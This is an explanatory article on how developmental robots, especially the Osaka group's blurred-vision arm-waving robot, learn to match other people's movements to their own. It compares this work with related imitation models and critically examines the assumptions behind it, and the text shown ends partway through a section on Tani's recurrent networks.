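# Self-other indistinction and mirror-neuron-style learning in infant robot models

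## What does it mean for an infant or a robot not to tell itself from others?

Self-other indistinction is a state in which a learner represents its own movements and another's in the same way, so it cannot tell them apart. According to some theories, human infants begin life in roughly this state. From 2011 on, roboticists at Osaka University, including Yukie Nagai, Yuji Kawai, Jimmy Baraglia and Minoru Asada, used robots to study what could develop from it. They concluded that the early confusion may be useful because it can leave a learner with a single representation for acting and for watching others act, which can support imitation, helping and perhaps empathy.

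In one experiment, an infant-like humanoid robot and a person faced each other and waved their arms. The robot's cameras captured only its own arms but the person's whole upper body, including the head and torso, and the person's gestures came two to three seconds after the robot's. With good eyesight, these differences are enough to tell the two apart. But Kawai, Nagai and Asada (2012), in *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning*, blurred the camera signal in space and time to imitate a young infant's vision, which made the robot's wave look much like the person's. The software grouped movements by similarity and put both waves in the same cluster, and nothing in the robot's visual memory recorded whose arm had moved.

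The robot's confusion comes partly from the model's design. Vision was its only sense, whereas an infant who waves an arm also feels the arm move. Kawai and colleagues list this among their assumptions, and it affects how far the result applies to children.

### Why roboticists build infants

Researchers build such robots to test an idea that they cannot test on children. Developmental psychologists have suggested that some kinds of immaturity, such as poor eyesight or a short memory, may temporarily help a child learn. Testing this on children would require a comparison group of infants without the immaturity, and no such infants exist. A modeller can instead run the same learning program with and without the immature ability and compare the results. Jeffrey Elman did this for memory, and his model learned language better when its memory started small. Nagai's group did it for vision. In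 *A Developmental Origin of the Mirror Neuron System*, Nagai (2012) reports that only the robot whose eyesight developed during learning came to match its own movements with another person's.

The field is called cognitive developmental robotics. *Cognitive Developmental Robotics Approach*, a page from the project that Asada led for the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes it as a "synthetic" approach, meaning that researchers try to understand development by building something that develops. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, who review robotics research on the self, similarly argue that because a robot has a body, researchers can use it to devise and test hypotheses about how a self develops.

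A robot that learns to imitate shows that a certain mechanism is enough to produce imitation, given everything else its builders put in. Even many successful runs can't show whether infants use that mechanism; that requires evidence from infants.

### Mirror neurons and the problem they pose

The Osaka group presents its robots as an explanation of where mirror neurons come from. A mirror neuron is active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform that action. One in a macaque might fire when the monkey picks up a peanut and again when it watches an experimenter pick one up. Researchers first reported these cells in 1992, in area F5 of the macaque's premotor cortex, a region that helps plan movement; the name came in 1996, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

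Kilner and Lemon's *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* (2013) covers the 25 papers that had by then reported recordings of mirror neurons in macaques. On average, about a third of the neurons sampled in F5 were mirror neurons, though the share ranged from a tenth to a half across papers. Many of these neurons match doing and seeing only loosely, responding when the monkey grips in one way and also when it sees someone grip in another. The robot's "mirror neuron system" that Nagai and Kawai describe is simpler. It is a set of connection strengths in a program, through which the sight of a gesture activates the robot's own command for that gesture.

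Any link of this kind has to overcome the correspondence problem of working out which of one's own motor commands matches a movement seen from outside. Pineda (2008), in *Sensorimotor cortex as a critical component of an 'extended' mirror neuron system*, quotes the psychologists Marcel Brass and Cecilia Heyes, who point out that an observer sees only the outward effects of muscle activity, so it is unclear how the observer's motor system could find the right muscles. *Imitation by social interaction* gives the example of a woman wiggling her ears, which anyone can see without knowing how she does it. The problem is worse for faces, because people cannot see their own while they copy someone else's.

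The robot models use motor babbling and Hebbian learning. Motor babbling is unplanned movement through which an infant or robot learns what its commands do. For example, a baby lying on its back kicks and sees its foot swing into view. Hebbian learning is a rule that strengthens the link between two units when they are active together. If the command to raise an arm coincides often enough with the sight of a rising arm, the sight alone will eventually activate the command.

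The third ingredient is prediction error, the difference between the sensory signal that a learner expected and the one it received. Nagai (2019), in *Predictive learning*, writes it as

e(t+1) = s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1)

where s(t+1) is the signal that arrives at the next moment and ŝ(t+1) is the learner's prediction of it. Take an infant who reaches for a rattle, and score a touch as 1 and no touch as 0. The infant expects to touch the rattle, so ŝ is 1. If the hand falls short, s is 0 and the error is −1. The infant can reduce errors like this by learning to predict better, or by acting so that the predicted state comes about, in this case by stretching a little further. Nagai builds a whole theory of early development on these two options. Better prediction is supposed to teach infants which signals come from their own bodies, and acting on predictions is supposed to produce their first social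 behaviour.

### Four things that "indistinction" can mean

Writers on this subject use "indistinction" and related terms, such as "assimilation" and "non-differentiation", for at least four conditions. A young infant may well be in all of them at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can also occur separately.

A learner may fail to tell two signals apart. Kawai and colleagues cite behavioural work in which five-month-olds had difficulty telling a live image of themselves from one delayed by two seconds. An adult can have a similar difficulty without any deeper confusion. For example, a woman might watch two gloved hands on a screen, one her own and the other a stranger's that copies every move. She keeps track of both hands, so she has a representation of each, but she cannot tell which is hers. She still knows who she is, and she has no interest in the stranger's plans.

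A system can use one representation for both self and other and still tell them apart, because one stage of processing can share the representation while another keeps the two separate. Once the arm-waving robot's vision had sharpened, it had separate visual clusters for its own gestures and the person's, but both clusters led to the same motor command. Human brains seem to have a comparable arrangement. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) recorded single neurons in people with tetraplegia and found that the superior parietal lobule, a region towards the top and back of the brain, uses a shared code for actions that a person intends and actions that the person observes. Someone who watches a friend lift a cup can have that code active and still know whose hand is on the cup.

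In monkeys, acting and watching share only part of their neural code, and the unshared part may help to keep track of who is acting. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons*, reports on recordings from 433 premotor neurons in two macaques. Single cells rarely behaved the same way in acting and watching. The overlap appeared across the whole population of mirror neurons and was incomplete even there. In the primary motor cortex, according to Kilner and Lemon, the mirror neurons that increase their firing when the monkey watches fire less than half as strongly as when it acts. Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026), in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, built artificial networks that reproduce the activity of the macaque's action-observation areas. They could decode from the networks who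 was acting, and silencing the inhibitory units disrupted the decoding. A shared code is therefore poor evidence of confusion between self and other. It also does not force imitation. Watching an action activates motor areas in the human brain, yet people do not imitate all the time, which Pineda treats as a puzzle.

A third condition is lacking a concept of self, and so being unable to think about oneself. Meltzoff (1990), in *Foundations for Developing a Concept of Self*, recalls that Dietrich Tiedemann in 1787 and Charles Darwin in 1877 considered when infants first recognise themselves in a mirror, and that both were convinced children had at least a primitive notion of self by about the age of two. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), robots tell their own bodies from others by matching the movement their joint sensors register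 with the movement in the camera image. This doesn't require a concept of self, a common code for one's own actions and other people's, or the adoption of anybody's goals.

Finally, a person may treat another's feeling or goal as their own. In emotional contagion, someone comes to feel what another feels without recognising that the feeling began with the other. For example, a man reads a string of anxious text messages from his brother, is on edge all morning and blames the coffee. He saw no movement, so he could not have confused his brother's body with his own or matched a seen action to one of his own, and he has an ordinary adult's concept of himself. The equivalent for goals is goal alignment, in which someone takes over another's goal as if it were their own, without representing the other's needs or feelings. For example, a passer-by sees someone fumble with the last piece of a jigsaw,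 reaches over and slots it in, perhaps without considering whether the other person wanted help or was enjoying the search.

A robot can fail to tell itself from others without taking over their goals, and this is the important case for judging the robot models. Early in its training, the arm-waving robot could not tell the two movements apart, had one visual cluster for both, and had no concept of self. It still did not take over anyone's goal, because the model gave it no goals to confuse with anyone else's.

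### From confusion to helping

The models' claim has four steps. *Emergence of mirror neuron system* (Nagai, Kawai and Asada, 2011) proposed the perceptual part, and *Emergence of Self Awareness in Robots Based on Predictive Learning* (Nagai, 2015) presented it alongside the group's work on helping.

1. Indistinction. With immature perception, the learner groups its own movements together with similar movements by other people.
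2. Shared mapping. As it babbles, the learner links each motor command to the group of movements that it sees at the time. Since the group also contains other people's movements, the command becomes linked to those as well.
3. Separation. Perception sharpens and the group splits into "mine" and "theirs", but both parts keep their link to the command.
4. Imitation, helping and empathy. The sight of another's action now activates the learner's own command for it, and social behaviour follows.

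The scheme is attractive because the learner never has to solve the correspondence problem as such. It has the mapping between the two bodies before it can tell them apart. Asada's project gave early confusion between self and other an even larger role. As JST presents it, the project's account of development rests on a principle of "subject-object inseparability", and representations detached from the infant's immediate situation, of the kind needed for make-believe play, develop only later.

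Indistinction, mapping and separation all concern perception and its links to movement, and the arm-waving robot went through each of them. Helping also requires a reason to act, which Nagai finds in prediction error. When a person fails at something the robot has learned to do, the outcome departs from the robot's prediction, and the robot can close the gap by completing the action itself. Nagai calls this motivation "non-social" and acknowledges that an infant that worked this way would only look as if it were helping. In the 2015 lecture, Nagai contrasts two theories of why infants help. In the first, infants share the other person's emotion and act out of concern for that person's needs, which requires them to tell self from other. The second theory, goal alignment, doesn't require that distinction, and Nagai's robots fit this theory.

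This makes the order of the steps less settled than a numbered list suggests. If infants help because they cannot yet tell their own actions from another's, as Nagai holds for the robot, this kind of helping does not depend on self-other distinction and could come before it. With empathy, however, someone who feels sorrow at a friend's loss and knows that the loss is the friend's has already made the distinction. Asada therefore proposes that empathy develops from emotional contagion alongside self-other distinction.

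This raises two separate questions. The first is how the mapping between seen and performed actions forms, and whether infants need a period of self-other confusion to acquire it. Psychologists disagree about whether the mapping is inborn or learned. The second is whether the mapping, once formed, gives an agent any other-directed motivation, meaning a motive to improve the other's welfare rather than to relieve its own distress or error. Research on mirror neurons gives some reason not to assume that it does. Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, conclude that the brain areas containing these neurons contribute to low-level processing, such as telling one type of grip from another, and not to inferring what the actor intends. If they are right, an agent could match every grasp it sees to one of its own without recognizing that the other person wants anything.

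## How did blurred vision lead a robot to match other people's movements to its own?

In 2011, Nagai and colleagues in the Osaka group proposed an explanation of how the mapping forms. They started from associative sequence learning, an existing psychological theory in which mirror neurons arise from correlated experience of seeing and doing. They objected that the theory's sensory representations were so simple that a learner built on it could not tell self from other. They wanted a robot that would match its own movements to other people's and still tell the two apart, so they let its eyesight improve while it learned.

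Kawai and colleagues refined the program in 2012. At each step, the new version blurs what the cameras recorded, sorts the result into a group of similar movements, and strengthens the link between that group and the motor command the robot has just carried out. The strength of the blur is set by a number called ψ (psi), the "maturational clock", which rises from 0, when vision is worst, to 1.

### What the robot sees

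The robot's program turns the camera images into optical flow, a field of arrows that show how far and in which direction each part of the image has moved. When an arm goes up, the arrows over it point up. Because the arrows don't show colour or texture, this step removes much of the evidence about whose arm it is before any blurring begins. A metal forearm and a woollen sleeve that move alike produce similar arrows.

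The program then blurs the arrows in direction, space and time. It sorts them into twelve directions, 30° apart, and lets each arrow count partly towards the other directions as well. It also spreads each signal over the surrounding parts of the image and over earlier and later moments. One formula, a Gaussian or bell curve, governs all of this:

f(z, z′, Z) = exp(−½ ((z − z′) / (Z − (Z − 1)ψ))²)

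Here z and z′ are two values on the same scale, such as two directions, and f is how much a signal at one counts at the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Z is the range of the scale, which is 180 for direction, the number of frames for time, and the width or height of the image for space. The expression after the division sign is the width of the blur, which equals Z at ψ = 0 and shrinks to a single unit at ψ = 1.

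Suppose an arrow points 30° away from one of the twelve directions. At ψ = 0, the width is 180, the fraction is 30/180, and f is about 0.99, so the 30° difference has almost no effect. At ψ = 0.9, the width is 180 − 179 × 0.9 = 18.9 and f drops to 0.28. At ψ = 1, f is almost zero.

For telling self from other, the partner's delay matters more than a 30° difference in direction. Suppose that a recording lasts five seconds at 30 frames a second, which makes Z = 150 for time and turns a two-second delay into 60 frames. The same formula then gives these overlaps:

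| ψ | Directions 30° apart | Directions 90° apart | Moments two seconds apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Even at the strongest blur, the robot in this example can tell up from sideways slightly better than it can tell a prompt movement from a late one. The method depends on a difference like this, because the blur has to hide who moved without hiding which movement it was. If it hid both, the robot would group all gestures together and could not learn which command goes with which gesture.

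Finally, the program divides the blurred signal into four time periods, four columns and four rows, and adds it up within each resulting block. Each block has twelve directions, so every gesture becomes a list of 4 × 4 × 4 × 12 = 768 numbers. Once ψ reaches 1, the robot detects the delay, so the person's numbers are smaller than the robot's for the same wave. Movements of the head and torso then show up as well.

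*視覚の精緻化が導くミラーニューロンシステムの発達モデル* (河合, 長井 and 浅田, 2011), a Japanese paper by the same three researchers, describes a cruder program in which vision improves in two jumps instead of gradually. At first the robot treats the whole image as one region, with four directions and one window of time, so it represents each gesture with four numbers. The second stage uses 64 numbers and the third uses 648. With a single region, the robot cannot tell a wave of the left arm from the same wave of the right, so the part of the mapping that distinguishes the arms has to form later.

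### From groups of movements to motor commands

The program sorts the lists with X-means, a method that groups similar items into clusters, each around a centre. X-means chooses the number of clusters using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters. The number grows as the robot sees more and its vision sharpens.

A Hebbian rule links the clusters to the six motor commands. If w is the strength of the link between a cluster and a command, then after each view

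w(new) = w(old) + α × β

where β is 1 for the command that the robot is carrying out and 0 for the other five. The value of α is 1 for the cluster that the view falls into, and it drops towards 0 for clusters that are less like that one. Nagai later presented this as predictive learning, although the rule contains no prediction error, on the grounds that both kinds of learning pick up regularities between movement and sensation.

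When vision sharpens and a cluster splits, the program sets each new cluster's initial links to an average of the old clusters' links, giving more weight to old clusters that are more similar to the new one. If a single old cluster held both the robot's wave and the person's, the two new clusters therefore both start with its links.

A simplified count shows why this works even when the partner does not imitate the robot. Suppose the blur makes the robot's and the partner's versions of each gesture look identical but keeps the six gestures distinct, and that over 36 steps each of the robot's gestures occurs once with each of the partner's. The robot waves both arms up and down in six of those steps, and each time the sight of its own arms adds one point to the link between the cluster for that gesture and the command that produces it. The partner makes the same gesture in one of those six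 steps, which adds a seventh point. The partner also makes it once alongside each of the robot's other five commands, which adds one point to the link between the cluster and each of those commands. The correct link is therefore seven times as strong as each of the others.

Then vision sharpens and the cluster splits in two. The new cluster for the partner's gesture keeps the seven points for the right command and one point for each wrong one. A robot with sharp vision from the beginning would have had a separate cluster for the partner, with one point for every command. It would not have learned which command matched, despite seeing the partner just as much.

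### The 2012 experiment

In the 2011 program, according to 河合 (Kawai) and colleagues, the designers set vision to improve after the robot had seen 70 different recordings and again after 105. Other modellers had tied such improvements to success at a task, such as reaching, but an infant learns many things at once, and a trigger for one task may come at the wrong time for another. Kawai and colleagues therefore tied ψ to the clustering. Whenever the number of clusters had stayed the same for n steps, ψ moved up one of 21 stages from 0 to 1.

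The researchers used M3-Neony, a robot with 22 degrees of freedom and a camera in each eye. The robot and the experimenter had the same six gestures: waving the right arm, the left arm or both, either vertically or horizontally. The paper notes that parents often imitate their infants, but to make the task harder, the researchers had the robot and the person each pick gestures at random. They recorded 120 sets of visual data beforehand and ran the learning offline, so what the robot learned could not affect its later gestures.

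The researchers compared two kinds of development, self-triggered and time-scheduled, with no development, where the robot had sharp vision from the first step. In the self-triggered kind, n was 2, 5, 10 or 20. In the time-scheduled kind, ψ followed a fixed curve over 300 steps, proportional to the elapsed time or to its square root, square or cube. They scored the mapping by dividing the average strength of the correct links to the partner's gestures by the average strength of the other links, and averaged the results over twenty trials.

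All three kinds of robot formed strong links between their commands and the sight of their own gestures. These links are easy to learn because the robot's own arm always follows the command. Only robots whose vision developed also formed strong links between their commands and the partner's gestures. Self-triggered development produced these links well when n was 5 or more. Among the fixed schedules, the quadratic and cubic ones did better than the linear and square-root ones.

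The successful schedules all keep vision poor for a long time and then sharpen it quickly. Halfway through the 300 steps, ψ has reached 0.71 on the square-root schedule and 0.5 on the linear one, but only 0.25 on the square and 0.13 on the cube. Self-triggered development follows a similar course without a preset schedule. Early on, new sights keep adding clusters, which slows development. Later, the number of clusters levels off and development speeds up. The choice of n matters for the same reason. There are twenty moves from the first stage to the last, so the robot could finish in 40 steps with n = 2 but needs at least 200 with n = 10.

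Kawai and colleagues report that self-triggered development produced the clearest mapping, and did so sooner. Since fixed schedules of the right shape also worked, the long blurred period seems to produce the mapping, and the trigger is a way to find a suitable length for that period. Someone still has to choose n. The researchers guess that it should be close to the number of gestures, but they had only one set of six gestures and did not test this.

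They then tested the links by having the robot watch its own arms wave vertically and then horizontally, and watch the person's arms do the same. Both sights activated the matching commands. With the 2011 version, 河合 (Kawai) and colleagues also had the robot imitate a sequence of two arm movements, which it reproduced after a delay, filling in the transition between them. Both tests are demonstrations, with no count of successes and failures or comparison with a robot that had sharp vision throughout. In the 2012 test, the program also matched views to clusters much more loosely than in training, so it is hard to say how much of the response came from the learned links alone.

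### Does it help if the robot moves irregularly?

The robots in these experiments had electric motors and moved with very regular timing, unlike an infant. Late in 2012, Baraglia, Nagai and colleagues tried the same method on Affetto, a child-like robot that runs on compressed air and whose movements vary much more in timing (*The Role of Temporal Variance in Motions*). The experimenter sat opposite the robot and copied each gesture as soon as it began. The researchers recorded 200 sets of data, trained the program on 100 and tested it on the rest, while ψ rose in steps of 0.05.

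The robot learned to link its commands well to the partner's gestures whether the timing varied little or a lot, but the links were stronger when it varied a lot. Baraglia and colleagues' explanation is that with more variable timing, the robot's movement and the partner's copy of it sometimes overlap, so the program treats them as more alike.

This sensibly extends the idea that similarity helps, and it suggests that clumsiness could be useful, as poor eyesight is. However, the partner in this experiment always imitated the robot, so the robot saw the right gesture every time it gave a command. A Hebbian learner can form the correct links from that alone, so the experiment can't show that the robot needed blurred vision.

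### What produced the mapping?

*Where do mirror neurons come from?*, a page on the associative theory, attributes the links between seeing and doing an action to experience in which the two happen at about the same time and one predicts the other. The partner in the 2012 experiment provided no such experience, because each of the six gestures was equally likely to follow any command the robot gave. The robot's commands were reliably paired only with the sight of its own arms.

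The robot learned the links by watching itself, and the blur extended them to the partner because the partner's movements looked similar. Nagai considers the model a bridge between theories of inborn and learned mapping, and it takes the idea of resemblance from the inborn theories. The robot's category of movement is broad enough to include the person's arms, so it can apply what it learned about its own movements to theirs without ever discovering that the person has a body like its own.

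The 2011 results are harder to interpret. The experimenter imitated the robot 30% of the time and otherwise chose one of six gestures at random. Because some random choices also matched, the experimenter made the robot's gesture about 42% of the time and each of the other gestures about 12%. 河合 (Kawai) and colleagues found no clear links to the partner's gestures after 350 steps when vision was sharp from the start, although a robot with perfect eyesight and a simple Hebbian rule should be able to use that difference. Perhaps sharp vision splits experience into so many small clusters that few of them collect enough examples. Their learning rule also weakened the links of distant clusters, which may have affected the results. This robot's failure does not show that occasional imitation by a partner is too weak a signal for infants to learn from.

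The researchers also built much of the resemblance into the set-up, because everything the partner did had exactly one counterpart among the robot's own gestures. Real infants also see adults make movements that infants cannot, such as pouring tea or tying shoelaces. A learner of this kind would have to put such movements in a new group with no matching motor command, or group them with the infant movement they most resembled. The second outcome would give the infant a false match, and none of the experiments measured how often that would happen.

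Sitting face to face also helped the robot match its partner's movements to its own, because the partner's right arm appeared on the same side of the robot's view as the robot's own left arm, as in a mirror. If the partner sat beside the robot, the same gesture would produce a different pattern of arrows. A blur strong enough to hide a large change in position would also hide the difference between left and right.

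The rule for splitting clusters, which lets new clusters inherit the early links, matters even more. Kawai and colleagues say they assume that these links survive. With a random partner, nothing the robot sees later could rebuild them, so if new clusters started from zero, the mapping would disappear as vision sharpened. The experiments vary how fast vision develops but include no robot without the inheritance rule. They show that a period of blur can create the mapping, but the mapping survives afterward because the program is designed to preserve it.

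The assumption is plausible, since a brain cell that responds to a wide range of movements could become more selective without immediately losing its connections to motor cells. It is less certain that those connections would last. In *認知発達の原理を探る* (2016), a Japanese review of the group's work, Nagai (長井) explains that after the split, only the links to the robot's own movements keep getting stronger, while those to the partner's movements are left over from the early period. The robot can use this difference in strength to tell its own movements from its partner's.

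Leftover links lose their advantage as experience accumulates. In the simplified count, another 36 steps with sharp vision would change the score from seven against one to eight against two, and 36 more would make it nine against three. The 2012 robot had little time for this to happen, because training stopped n steps after ψ reached 1, and links in that program never weaken. An infant, however, has years of good eyesight ahead. If unused connections in the brain fade, the early matches would probably need reinforcing, which a parent could do by imitating the infant.

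Movements learned late pose a similar problem. The researchers expect that new gestures learned partway through would add clusters and slow the rise of ψ, leaving time to match them while vision is still poor. But ψ never decreases, so gestures learned after it reaches 1 could not be matched this way. Adults with good eyesight learn dance steps and sign language by watching others, so a blurred period could explain only the beginnings of human imitation.

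It is also unclear whether poor vision has to come first. The robot needs a coarse description of a movement to find the match and a sharp one to tell who moved, but a program could compute both from the same images at the same time. The program could link the robot's commands to the coarse clusters and use the sharp ones to track who is acting. The robot would then learn the mapping without ever confusing itself with anyone. The Osaka group didn't test this alternative, because they compared vision that develops with vision that is sharp throughout. Their results support the idea that a coarse description helps, but they don't establish that the robot must go through a stage of confusion.

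### Movements that the robot cannot see itself make

Because the robot learns by watching itself, it has serious difficulty matching other people's facial expressions to its own. It does not see itself smile, so none of its visual clusters contains a smile that someone else's could resemble. Blurrier vision does not help. If a partner made faces at random, the robot would see a smile equally often with each of its own facial commands, and would learn no match.

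*Self-Other Motion Equivalence Learning for Head Movement Imitation* (2005) describes an earlier model that dealt with head turning, another movement that a robot cannot see itself make. The robot tracked a person's face. When the person turned, the robot turned its own head to follow, so it moved while seeing a movement in the same direction, and it learned the link within a few minutes. Tracking gave the robot ordinary correlated experience of its own movements and the person's. This method works for heads because following a moving face means moving one's own head the same way, but watching a smile does not require smiling.

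A parent who smiles back, or a mirror, would provide the missing pairing between making a smile and seeing one. The robot could learn this link with perfect eyesight, so blurred vision would not be necessary.

河合 (Kawai) and colleagues also propose adding touch, hearing and the sense of the body's own position and movement, which could let a robot feel its face move without seeing it. But blurring makes two signals resemble each other only if they are already on the same scale, as two directions are. A stretch in the cheek and a moving patch in a camera image have no common scale unless the designers supply one. They could, for instance, describe both by timing alone, so that a slow movement the robot feels would resemble a slow movement it sees. That might be enough to tell a yawn from a blink, but probably not a smile from a pout.

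## Have other robots learned to imitate by taking someone else's body for their own?

Several robots have, and the first did so more simply than the Osaka robots. From 1998, Philippe Gaussier, Pierre Andry and colleagues in France built robots whose programs treat a person's movement as the robot's own. These robots never distinguish self from other, and they imitate without learning anything about other people. The blurred-vision robot that Kawai and colleagues built confused the two only temporarily and developed a self-other mapping.

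### Imitation by correcting an error

The first of these robots could only drive around. When a person walked in front of it, the camera image changed, and the program treated the change as an unplanned movement by the robot. The robot moved to cancel the change and so followed the person. Andry, Gaussier and Nadel, in *From Visuo-Motor Development to Low-level Imitation*, apply the same idea to a robot arm. They describe the robot as a homeostat, a device that acts to keep something steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. The robot keeps the position where the camera sees its hand in agreement with the position given by its joint sensors.

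The robot first has to learn how to compare a point in a flat image with a set of joint angles. It moves its arm at random in quiet surroundings and builds a map from joint angles to places in the image. Several postures can put the hand in the same place, so the program stores a small group of postures for each place. For up-and-down movements, a rough map took 300 learning steps and a finer one took 8,000.

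For imitation, the researchers turned the camera 90° away from the arm, so that the robot could not see itself. Suppose a person now stands in front of the camera and raises a hand. The program repeats four steps:

1. Seeing. It subtracts successive images to find what has moved, and picks the spot with the most movement. On a waving arm this is usually the hand, because the turning of every joint adds to the hand's speed. Call this position V.
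2. Feeling. It reads the joint sensors and uses the learned map to work out where the robot's own hand should appear. Call this position P.
3. Comparing. A neural field, which is a row of units that excite and inhibit one another, forms a hump of activity with its peak at V.
4. Moving. The slope of the hump at P sets the direction and speed of the joints. The arm moves until P reaches the peak, where the slope is zero.

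If f(x) is the activity at position x, each joint turns at speed f′(P). The researchers tested the last two steps with the camera off by stimulating unit 55 of the field, then unit 105. The units are 1.5° apart, so the arm had to move about 75°, and it stopped within 3° of the target. With the camera on, the hump moved with the person's hand and the arm followed. The robot copied vertical strokes, squares and circles in real time. The paper gives examples but no success rate.

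Andry, Gaussier and colleagues, in *A Developmental Approach for low-level Imitations*, argue from this design that a robot can imitate at a low level without any internal model of the other person. That seems right, but the robot copies very little. It matches the position of a single point, and its joints can get there in any way, so the correspondence problem hardly arises. Since its vision registers only movement, it would probably copy a ball swinging on a string just as well. The researchers also had to create the confusion between self and other by keeping the robot's own arm out of view. Otherwise the camera would have picked up whichever moved more, the arm or the person.

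A robot that keeps mistaking someone else's body for its own has trouble taking turns. In *Autonomous learning and reproduction of complex sequences*, Andry, Gaussier and Nadel added units that learn to predict the next position in a sequence, so that the robot could repeat it later. The robot's arm had broken, so they used the two joints that move the camera. They taught the robot a circle and then a path that went up, right, left and down, which took about twenty demonstrations. The experimenter had to monitor the robot's internal activity and stop moving when the predictions became strong enough to drive the robot's movements. Otherwise the sight of the experimenter's hand competed with the predictions, and the robot's behaviour became unstable.

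The method also fails for faces, because the robot has no sensor that indicates where its smile should appear in the image. *Proprioception and imitation* describes another method, in which a robot head made facial expressions and a human partner copied them, as a parent does by smiling back at a baby. The program learned which visual features went with which expression, and after a few minutes the robot could imitate the partner.

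### Robots that learn only from their own movements

Yasuo Kuniyoshi and colleagues built a robot that learned by watching its own arms, as the Osaka robot did, but with no one else present. *From visuo-motor self learning to early imitation* (2003) describes how the robot explored its own movements while a network learned which sights went with which motor commands. In their review of mirror neuron models, Oztop, Kawato and Arbib (2006) class the network as an associative memory, which can retrieve a whole stored pattern from part of it. If the robot has stored the command for raising an arm together with the visual flow of a rising arm, the flow alone can retrieve the command.

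A person then stood in front of the robot and made similar arm movements. The robot had never seen a human arm, and the images differed considerably in detail from those of its own arm. It still recognised some of the movements and responded with its own versions.

The robot's vision registered movement coarsely from the start, and the match did not depend on its vision sharpening later. This supports the suspicion that the match came from coarse vision in the Osaka experiments too. Kuniyoshi's robot was confused in the limited sense that its memory held only its own movements, so anything it recognised had to be one of them.

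Nagai and Asada later worked on a model with the same limitation and much better vision. Seker, Ahmetoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation and Mirror Systems in Robots through Deep Modality Blending Networks*, simulated a robot arm that pushed or grasped an object on a table. They recorded 100 of its actions, as camera images and joint angles, and trained the network on 80 of them. One part of the network turns images into a list of numbers, R(image), and another turns joint angles into a list of the same length, R(joint). The network then mixes them:

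R = p × R(image) + (1 − p) × R(joint)

The program draws p at random between 0 and 1 at every training step. The network must use R to reconstruct both the images and the joint angles at any moment of the action. It must work out the joint angles almost entirely from the images when p is close to 1, and the reverse when p is close to 0. Over training, the two lists for the same moment become nearly identical.

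The researchers then switched off the joint signal and showed the network a picture of another robot arm, either across the table or on the left. All ten versions of the network, each trained from a different random start, produced the matching action for both positions. Versions trained on images alone did so six times out of ten for one position and four for the other, so the robot's sense of its own joints helped it interpret another's arm.

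The blurred-vision robot, by contrast, depended on sitting face to face with its partner. Seker and colleagues checked whether their network was just finding the most similar picture it had seen. In both test scenes, the training image with the most similar pixels came from the wrong action, while the one with the most similar shared code came from the right action. But two scenes is a small test, and the network predicted the movements without carrying them out.

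The action the network predicted for its own arm depended on how much of the other robot's arm was visible. When an arm across the table pulled the object towards itself, the network predicted that its own arm would pull the object towards its own base. When the researchers erased everything except the hand, it predicted a push to the far side, in the same direction as the other robot had moved the object. Adding the other robot's base to the picture brought back the pull. Perhaps the network treats a hand without a body as its own hand, reaching across the table. If so, this led it to copy the effect on the object, and it needed some sign of a second body to copy the action from the other robot's point of view.

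### Matching people without mistaking them for oneself

Nagai's head-tracking robot, from *Self-Other Motion Equivalence Learning for Head Movement Imitation*, uses a designer-supplied code that represents the person's movements and its own in the same way. Optical flow from the person's head activates direction units, and units of the same kind represent the robot's own turns. When the robot follows a face to the left, the two "left" units are active together, and a Hebbian rule links them.

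A companion paper, Nagai's *Joint Attention Development in Infant-like Robot based on Head Movement Imitation*, suggests that even practice at following a face may be unnecessary. It proposes that a robot first learns to copy head turns and then learns joint attention, which means looking where someone else is looking, but the experiment skipped the first stage. An infant-like robot called Infanoid learned joint attention from 200 recorded examples and then found the object a person was looking at in 18 of 20 trials. Its network still learned to link each of eight directions of head movement to a turn in the same direction. The person always turned towards the object, so the robot found it by turning the same way.

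Triesch, Jasso and Deák (2007), in *Emergence of Mirror Neurons in a Model of Gaze Following*, build a whole model on this idea. Their simulated infant can look at 64 places around it and gets a reward for looking at something interesting. A caregiver sits opposite and tends to look at the most interesting object in the room. The infant learns from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got:

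δ = r + γ × v(next) − v(now)

Here r is the reward, v is the value the infant assigns to a situation, and γ is the weight it gives to the future, which the researchers set at 0.2. Suppose the caregiver looks towards a toy and the infant happens to look there too. If the infant values the current situation at 0.3, the toy at 1 and the next situation at 0.5, then δ = 1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. A positive δ strengthens the link between the sight of the caregiver looking that way and the infant's own unit for looking there.

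After 900,000 steps, or about 125 hours of simulated time, the units that plan a look to a given place were also active when the caregiver looked in that direction. They behaved much like mirror neurons, except that an interesting object alone could activate them, which is not typical of the grasping neurons in monkeys. The infant never confused the caregiver with itself, and the program had no mechanism for comparing bodies.

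The infant in this model learns to match the caregiver's behaviour because of what that behaviour predicts. Triesch and colleagues point out that the same mechanism would link two different actions if an animal gained by doing one whenever another animal did the other. This learning also depends on the infant's interest in the caregiver. When the researchers made the caregiver's face less interesting, gaze following developed slowly or not at all.

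Two agents can also be linked through an object. Metta and Fitzpatrick, in *Modeling the development of mirror neurons*, had a robot poke toys in four ways and learn how each one moved. A toy car rolls along its length, but a bottle rolls at right angles to its length. When a person poked a toy, the robot compared the toy's path with the way that toy usually rolls. It then chose a poke that would achieve the same goal, even if that took a different movement. Oztop and colleagues' model of grasping similarly represents an action by the path of the hand relative to the object. That path is much the same whoever the hand belongs to, so a learner can train on its own grasps and then recognise other people's.

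### How one network can perform and recognise a movement

Jun Tani's networks show most clearly how a single system can serve for both acting and watching. Ito and Tani (2004), in *On-line imitative interaction with a humanoid robot*, used one to control the arms of QRIO, a small humanoid made by Sony. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it feeds some of its output back in as input and so keeps track of what has just happened. At each moment it predicts what comes next:

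(û(t+1), r̂(t+1)) = F(u(t), r(t), c(t), p)

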